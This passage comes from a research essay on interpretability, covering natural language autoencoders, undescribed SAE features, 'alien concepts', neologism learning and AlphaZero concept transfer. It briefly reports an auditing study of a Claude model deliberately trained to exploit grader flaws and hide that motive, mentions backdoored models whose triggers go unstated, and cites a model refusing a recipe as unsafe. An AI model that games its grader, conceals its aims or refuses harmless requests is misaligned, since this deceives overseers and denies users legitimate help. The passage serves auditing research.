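Researchers can test some of these claims by intervening. When Opus 4.6 was given a couplet's first line, which ended in "grab it", the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The model stopped using "rabbit", and about half the time it used "mouse" or "house" as the new rhyme, as intended. This intervention is decent evidence for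 the claim about the rhyme, but the reconstruction score would have been the same without it.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the activation contained only human concepts. The verbalizer could in principle copy out the input text, and a reconstructor built from the target model's layers could then recompute the activation from it. This would reproduce any alien concept in the activation, even if the copied text had no word for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do see some copying, although the length limit rules out copying long passages in full.

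### The missing 20 to 40 percent

The opposite mistake is to treat the unexplained variance as the part that language can't express. Several ordinary limits could account for it.

One limit is the length of the description. Suppose an activation varies equally and independently in 600 directions, following a bell curve in each, and the description carries 600 bits of information. By a standard result in information theory, the description leaves at least 2⁻², or 25 percent, of the variance unexplained. With 1,200 bits, the minimum falls to about 6 percent. These minimums would apply even if every concept had a word.

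In practice, length may not be the tightest limit. In an experiment on another small model, Qwen3-8B, a mild length penalty shortened descriptions by 28 percent with no loss of accuracy, and a stronger one shortened them by about 40 percent but lowered accuracy by only 0.015. The verbalizer evidently wasn't making full use of the length available.

The amount of training also limits how much of an activation can be put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the variance explained grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes much more training than the last. For Gemma 3 27B, raising the variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. They chose when to stop partly on practical grounds, so the final figure depends partly on the training budget.

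The verbalizer may also miss wording that would improve the reconstruction. In a quick follow-up to the Qwen2.5-7B replication, a reconstructor given the exact last 64 tokens of the passage explained 0.81 of the variance, compared with 0.67 to 0.70 for the replication's finished NLAs and 0.75 for Anthropic's NLA on the same model, which was trained on more documents. When the verbalizer had to produce those 64 tokens itself, before reinforcement learning, the figure was 0.19. So some short texts recover part of what the NLA misses, but the verbalizer couldn't produce them from the activation. Quoting a passage is different from describing an activation, so this doesn't prove that a good description of the missing part exists.

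Finally, some kinds of information do not reduce the loss. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations of length 1, pointing up, down, left and right. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of them, but the reconstructor must output a single vector, also of length 1. If it outputs "right", the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. Without the description, the average is also 2. The description halves the possibilities but leaves the average error unchanged, so training does not favour it.

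Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some of what an activation contains can't be put into words. They mention models with an implanted backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. Such a model may be unable to state its trigger even when other tools can detect it.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) identifies, for each token in the vocabulary, the direction in the activations that, averaged over many texts, most directly makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Only a small number of these directions are strongly active at a time, and most of the model's features lie outside the set they form. The model can therefore readily put only a small part of its activity into words, though a separately trained verbalizer or a person may be able to describe activity that the model can't report.

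### What this adds for single features

NLAs describe everything active on a token together instead of labeling individual dictionary features, and nobody can tell from the text which part of the activation led to which sentence. Meng and colleagues' trained verbalizer does take a single feature's direction, but they trained and tested it only on features that already had good descriptions.

An NLA's descriptions can, however, include ideas that have no entry in the dictionary. Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. SAE features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the motive behind them, which NLA descriptions sometimes included. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), automated auditors with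 an NLA identified the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts without access to the training data, compared with less than 3 percent for auditors with other tools.

The missing concept here was easy to express in English. The result is less clear as evidence about the activations, because the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, and its weights may already have contained information about the motive.

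An NLA could suggest new descriptions for a feature like 582 in Gemma-2-9b, whose passages had no pattern that a judge could see. Researchers could run the NLA on tokens where the feature is active and on similar tokens where it isn't, then look for themes that recur only in the first group. The activation can carry information from much earlier in the text, so this might reveal a pattern that 32-token excerpts cut off. Any description found this way would still need the usual tests on new texts, because so much of what NLAs produce is made up.

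Researchers could also run the SAE on the activation rebuilt from the text and check whether feature 582 is still active. If it is active when it was active in the original, and inactive when it was not, the text has conveyed whatever the feature responds to, even if no sentence names it. Deleting sentences one at a time would then show which of them matter. If the feature is lost in the rebuilt activation even with the full text, the cause could be any of the limits that leave 20 to 40 percent of the variance unexplained.

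## Do undescribed features show concepts outside human vocabulary?

If nobody can put feature 582 into words, people may lack a word for a concept they could learn, or they may be unable to grasp the concept at all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reserve the term "alien concept" for the second case, in which a machine's concept remains "effectively untranslatable" into human terms. The term excludes unfamiliar concepts that people would understand with effort, a good translation or a good explanation.

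Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that AI systems built on neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. In the strong version, people can understand everything important to such a system's behaviour. In the weak version, they can understand most of it, given enough time, memory aids and other tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they don't argue for the conjecture's truth. They argue that interpretability research depends on it, because it is unclear how the research could proceed if most of a model's concepts were beyond human understanding. This dependence is a reason to hope the conjecture is true, but it isn't evidence for it.

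In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) take seriously the possibility that models use concepts people can't describe. Part of their case is a counting argument. If a model has N possible internal states, there are 2^N ways to divide them into two groups. There are far fewer short descriptions, so most of these divisions don't have one. The researchers acknowledge that most of the divisions are arbitrary and play no role in the model, and they leave it as an empirical question whether models use any that people can't describe.

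The counting argument doesn't apply to SAE features, because Pierucci and colleagues count mathematics and computer code as descriptions, and every SAE feature has an exact mathematical description. For feature 582, that description consists of 3,584 encoder weights, an offset and a threshold, but nobody has explained what the feature detects.

### From a failed description to an alien concept

The inference from an undescribed feature to an alien concept goes roughly like this:

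1. The feature is a unit that the model uses.
2. A competent describer with adequate evidence fails to describe it.
3. The failure persists with longer descriptions, examples and new words.
4. So the feature stands for an alien concept.

The main objection to premise 1 is that the feature may be an artefact of the dictionary. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) uses an analogy to explain why a good reconstruction doesn't rule this out. Suppose someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten columns. Many columns will be identical, so the same column can help to rebuild many different words. Those words have a pattern of ink in common, but the pattern has nothing to do with their meanings. An SAE feature that helps to rebuild many activations could be a similar artefact.

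Researchers can test whether the model uses an undescribed feature, which would be evidence that the feature represents a concept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the model uses that information, and if inserting the pattern where it doesn't belong can make the model mistake an input for one that has the property. But researchers have to name the property before they can apply these criteria, and they can't do that for an undescribed feature.

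Pierucci and colleagues suggest testing a feature by its effect on the output, even if that effect makes no sense to anyone. Researchers change the feature's activity, measure some effect, and check that random changes of the same size don't have the same effect. They then repeat the test on new data. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, the effect is a higher probability that the first and fifteenth words of the output both contain the letter "a". The test could show that a feature matters before anyone knows what it is for. But an arbitrary mixture of two underlying features would also have reproducible effects, so the test wouldn't show that the feature is a single unit.

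One objection to premise 2 is that the describer may not have been competent or had enough evidence. Grindrod, a philosopher of language, gives an example from Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model. The automatic description of one feature is about physical actions and states that involve force or effort, but the passages that activate it most strongly contain verbs that go with parts of the body, as in "his knees flexed" and "her nostrils flared". Grindrod noticed this partly grammatical pattern, which the automatic description leaves out.

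If linguists, programmers and the strongest language models all failed to describe a feature, even with long passages to read and the freedom to write their own test texts, incompetence would no longer be a plausible explanation. This argument is good in principle, but the studies that found so many badly described features relied on much less effort. Pierucci and colleagues add that researchers mostly look for concepts they can already name, so it isn't surprising that they mostly find familiar ones. SAEs partly escape this criticism because their training uses no labels, although researchers then judge the features by whether they can label them.

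Premise 3 may be impossible to satisfy, because every concept may in principle have a description in ordinary language, even if it is long and cumbersome. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) concede this possibility in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, although they argue that people need new words to understand machines.

The reply is that a description stops counting as a translation once it is too long for people to use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think of explanations as compressed accounts that help someone understand, and point out that a zip file is compressed but doesn't help anyone understand. The limit on length is vague and depends on the tools people have, so a concept can be more or less alien.

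Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow if the feature represents no concept. It might do internal bookkeeping, like the features that regulate the model's uncertainty. Whether a feature represents a concept also depends on how "concept" is defined. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) uses a very broad definition, under which "neuron 1383 fires" is a machine concept, so every undescribed feature trivially qualifies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, requires a coherent, reusable unit of information, which needn't have a natural human description.

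Researchers can test whether a feature is coherent without describing it, for instance by checking whether a second network can learn from examples to recognise the texts that activate it. A feature that passes could still be an artefact, like the "sta" feature. A serious candidate for an alien concept would be a feature that the model demonstrably uses and another network can learn, but that people can't learn even with examples, time and tools.

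### Two invented features

Suppose a feature is active on an arbitrary list of 1,000 words and on nothing else. An explainer that has to be concise will fail to describe it, because hardly any such list has a short description. Singling out one list of 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 8,070 bits, while a 20-word description from the same vocabulary can carry at most 20 × log₂ 100,000, or about 332 bits.

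The feature would get a very low description score and look like a good candidate under premise 2. But it fails premise 3, because the list is a complete description. It runs to about two pages, every entry is an ordinary word, and a scorer that had the list could predict the feature's activity perfectly. People would know exactly what activates the feature but not why those words are grouped together, and if the list really is arbitrary, there is no reason for the grouping.

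A list can also look arbitrary when the reader is looking for the wrong kind of pattern. "Go", "buy", "sing" and "think" have little in common in meaning, but all four have an irregular past tense. If a second network trained on half of the 1,000 words did better than chance on the rest, it would be worth looking for such a rule.

The second invented feature is one that people can learn to recognise from examples but can't define. People often have this kind of knowledge. Most native English speakers know that "a big red ball" sounds right and "a red big ball" doesn't, but few could state the rule. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* proposes testing whether someone understands a machine concept by asking them to predict it on new examples. For this feature, a person could study texts that do and don't activate it, then sort 20 new ones. Someone who was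 guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2 percent of the time.

A feature that people could learn this way would be outside their existing vocabulary but not beyond their understanding. They could name it, teach it to one another with examples, and use the name in sentences. An explainer that has to produce a definition would fail on it every time, so some features in the "noisy" category could be of this kind. Nobody knows whether any are, because the judges in those studies never tried to learn a feature and then take a test on it.

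Passing the test wouldn't prove that people had learned the same thing as the model. They might have learned a cue that usually accompanies the feature, so the new texts would have to separate the feature from likely cues. They also might still not know how the model uses the feature.

A feature can also be easy to describe but hard to recognise. For example, nobody could recognise just by reading a feature that is "active when the previous 1,000 words contain an odd number of e's". A fair test of premise 3 therefore has to try definitions and examples separately, and let people use tools such as a program that counts letters.

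### What the exceptions might hide

The search for alien concepts has so far focused on features with bad descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues think a good description can mislead too. They assume that humans and machines form different concepts, and they expect careful inspection to reveal differences even in concepts the two seem to share.

Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a neuron that OpenAI researchers found in 2017 and called the "sentiment neuron". Its activity tracks fairly well whether a text is positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would rather give it a new label, such as "machine sentiment", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways, but they don't show what those ways are.

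If Pierucci and colleagues are right, a feature's description could score very well even if the feature represents something else. They imagine a feature that is active on a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "Violated expectations" would describe all of these reasonably well. But the model might group them by a more specific relation that this phrase only approximates, and the difference would appear as scattered, unexplained errors when the description is scored.

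But exceptions to a feature's description usually have more ordinary causes than a concept humans have no words for. The "mentions of living rooms" feature misses the French phrase, and the "starts with S" feature misses "short" because of absorption. Both exceptions are easy to state in English once someone has noticed them. People also disagree about whether a text is positive, so some mismatch between their judgments and a feature's activations is expected.

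The exceptions would be interesting if they followed a pattern of their own, went beyond the usual disagreement among people, and affected what the model does. For the sentiment neuron, researchers could collect reviews that people agree are positive but that the neuron's activity marks as negative. If the model continues them as positive reviews, the neuron is just an imperfect detector of ordinary sentiment. If it continues them as negative reviews, as the neuron's activity predicts, that is better evidence that the model uses a different concept.

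Hewitt and colleagues doubt that the gap between human and machine concepts will close as models improve. They argue that models will probably go on reacting to small changes in a prompt that mean nothing to people, and that superhuman systems will widen the gap, since people by definition don't know how to do what those systems do. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because a system can be superhuman by calculating more or by combining familiar ideas in new ways, without having any concept that people lack.

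### Teaching a model a new word

New words are one of the remedies in premise 3, and researchers have tried adding them to a model's vocabulary. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught new words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model. The procedure has four steps:

1. Add a word to the vocabulary, with a vector of its own that starts as a copy of some unrelated word's vector.
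2. Take ordinary questions and add a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank. Pair each question with an answer that shows the intended quality and one that doesn't.
3. Adjust the new word's vector until the model prefers the first kind of answer. Nothing else in the model changes.
4. Ask the model what the word means, then replace the word with the model's own definition and see whether the answers have the same quality.

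They tried seven simple qualities, with 700 training questions for each, and expressed the results as the share of a gap that each word or definition closed:

```
gap closed = (score with the word or definition − ordinary score)
             / (score of the training answers − ordinary score)
```

A value of 100 percent means that the model's answers had as much of the quality as the training answers did. To produce the long definitions, a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed a 12-part questionnaire about the word into a single instruction.

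| Quality | New word | Long definition | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the definitions worked nearly as well as the words, even though the training data contained no definitions. A model can therefore sometimes describe what it has learned only from examples.

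The most relevant row is "like", where the new word worked perfectly, but the model's long definition closed only a third of the gap and its best synonym closed almost none of it. Yet the quality is just frequent use of the word "like", which is easy to describe. If researchers hadn't known what they had taught, they might have concluded that the model could use a concept nobody could express. A failed definition is therefore weak evidence that a concept lies outside human vocabulary, even when the definition comes from the model that uses the concept.

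A definition can score well on this test by causing the right behaviour, even if it doesn't accurately describe what the word means. The definition for wrong answers closed 127 percent of the gap, and it included an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters. Random strings are only one kind of wrong answer, and a fluent paragraph with a false date is another. Similarly, an NLA's description can allow a good reconstruction without being true.

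The synonyms include what Hewitt and colleagues call machine-only synonyms, which look wrong to people but affect the model as intended. In an early trial, they trained a new word on one-sentence answers, and the model listed "lack" as a synonym. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65 percent of the way to one sentence. It also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. In a short summary of the work, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt adds that "lack" matched the terse tone of the new word's answers better than "single-sentence" did.

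This is a strange use of an English word, but the concept is an ordinary one that "terse" would describe. Many of the other odd synonyms may partly reflect the word each vector was copied from in step 1, rather than what the vector learned afterwards. The word for short answers started as a copy of "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The word for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single".

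Hewitt and colleagues ran a harder test with a quality that people can't easily judge. They trained a new word for answers that a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. With this word in the prompt, 66.7 percent of Gemma's answers met the criterion, compared with 28.1 percent with five examples instead. They trained the word together with one for short answers and one for answers with more numbers. When prompts asked for all three qualities at once, the combined score was 0.48 with the new words and 0.39 with examples.

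This quality has a short definition, but it is not obvious how to describe the answers that have it, so it resembles a feature that people know only by its number. Much of this quality may be brevity. When asked for probable answers, Gemma gave short ones 63 percent of the time, and when asked for short answers, it gave probable ones 72 percent of the time. When asked for answers that were both probable and full of numbers, it gave short ones only 4 percent of the time, and 24 percent of its answers met the probability criterion. That is still better than the 11 percent it achieved from examples, so the word conveys something besides brevity. The experiment tested only whether Gemma could follow the word, so whether it could explain the word remains untested.

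In all these cases, researchers chose the quality in advance. An experiment in Hewitt and colleagues' earlier paper came closer to testing a concept that originated in the model. They had a Gemma model write several answers to each question and score them, then trained a word on the difference between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. By the model's own scoring, its answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 when it was asked for answers that were "extremely" this word, and 3.2 when it was asked for answers that were "extremely not" this word. In one example, the first request produced an effusive recipe for tiramisu, and the second produced a refusal to give any recipe in case it was unsafe. The model's standard for a good answer may be slightly odd, but it can be described in ordinary language.

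Later work has mostly developed new words as a way to control models:

- *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) reports that new words beat a common form of fine-tuning on the same training data. Asked what a new word meant, the model occasionally answered with words it had made up.
- *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains a word on definitions of a concept instead of examples. Asking for the concept strengthened the behaviour, and asking for its absence weakened it.
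- *Skill Neologisms* (2026) proposes new words for skills that a model can combine without any change to its other weights.
- *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains the model to write the new word as well as read it, and teaches the word through questions about a trait.

None of these experiments started from an undescribed SAE feature, although *Concept Tokens* mentions a combination with SAEs as future work. To adapt the method, researchers could increase a feature's activity, collect the model's answers, train a new word on how these differ from its normal answers, and ask the model what the word means. If the definition worked when they put it back into the prompt, it would be a new description of the feature's effects. A failure would mean little because, as Hewitt acknowledges in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, nobody knows under what conditions models can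 define what they have learned.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess is a positive control because a machine very probably has concepts that people lack, and researchers can test whether people can learn them. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became far stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without seeing human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for new concepts in the program and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

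They define a concept as a useful unit of knowledge, and represent it as a direction v in AlphaZero's activations. To find one, they take a position, the line of play that AlphaZero prefers, and a worse line that it considered and rejected. They then look for the sparsest direction that separates the two:

```
minimise ‖v‖₁   such that   v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ   for every move t
```

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after move t in the preferred and rejected lines, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. The direction, found without human labels, therefore represents something the better plan has more of at every step. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

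Most directions found this way are well known or useless, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first was teachability, meaning whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn the concept. To ensure that this version had not already learned it, they required it to choose the same move as the finished one in less than 20 percent of the concept's positions, which removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then trained it on some of the concept's positions and tested it on the others. They kept the concept if this training worked better than training on random positions.

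The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main patterns in AlphaZero's activations on its own games, and then from the patterns in its activations on human games. A concept passed if the patterns from AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This filter removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts.

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles for three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The grandmasters were given no labels or explanations, so they had to work out what the puzzles had in common.

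| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. For one concept, a grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. In one of the concept's puzzles, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small weakness near the opponent's king and then retreats it, which prepares a queen sacrifice for long-term advantage. Each idea is familiar, but the combination goes against ordinary principles. The grandmaster called a plan in another puzzle for the same concept "not natural".

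Schut and colleagues give rough descriptions of the concepts but warn that these may not capture them fully. For one concept, they say it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles have in common. That concept is the closest real counterpart to the invented feature that people can learn but can't define. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the study, described the knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The concepts that the grandmasters learned were therefore new to people but not alien by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition.

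The evidence that the players learned the concepts is modest. The average improvement was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. With eight improvements, three ties and two declines, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error can't be less than about 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The average improvement is still more than twice that minimum. But the second set of puzzles may have been easier, and seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the players to look for surprising moves in general. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions would have helped rule out these explanations.

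The study also can't show how common alien concepts are. The teachability filter tested whether another version of AlphaZero could learn a concept, so it didn't directly remove concepts that AlphaZero can learn but people can't. Participants didn't improve on five of the 13 concepts. Those failures could easily be due to chance, since each phase had only four puzzles per concept and study time was limited, but it could also be that people can't learn one or more of the concepts from examples.

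If people can learn concepts from AlphaZero, which never saw human play, they may find a language model's concepts easier still, because language models learn mostly from human writing and human categories are among the main patterns in it. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* predicted human chess concepts from the system's activations and found that it contains many ideas familiar to human players. This gives some support to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture, but chess is a small, closed domain, and a language model has to deal with everything people write about.

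The differences also make the experiment hard to repeat with a language model. In chess, a better move wins more games, so researchers can tell whether a concept is useful, and centuries of recorded games give them a fair idea of what people already know. For a feature like 582, nobody knows what a correct use of it would look like or whether it is new. Grandmasters were best placed to learn AlphaZero's concepts because they already played chess extremely well, but they have no obvious counterpart for language models, since few people have practised predicting the next token.
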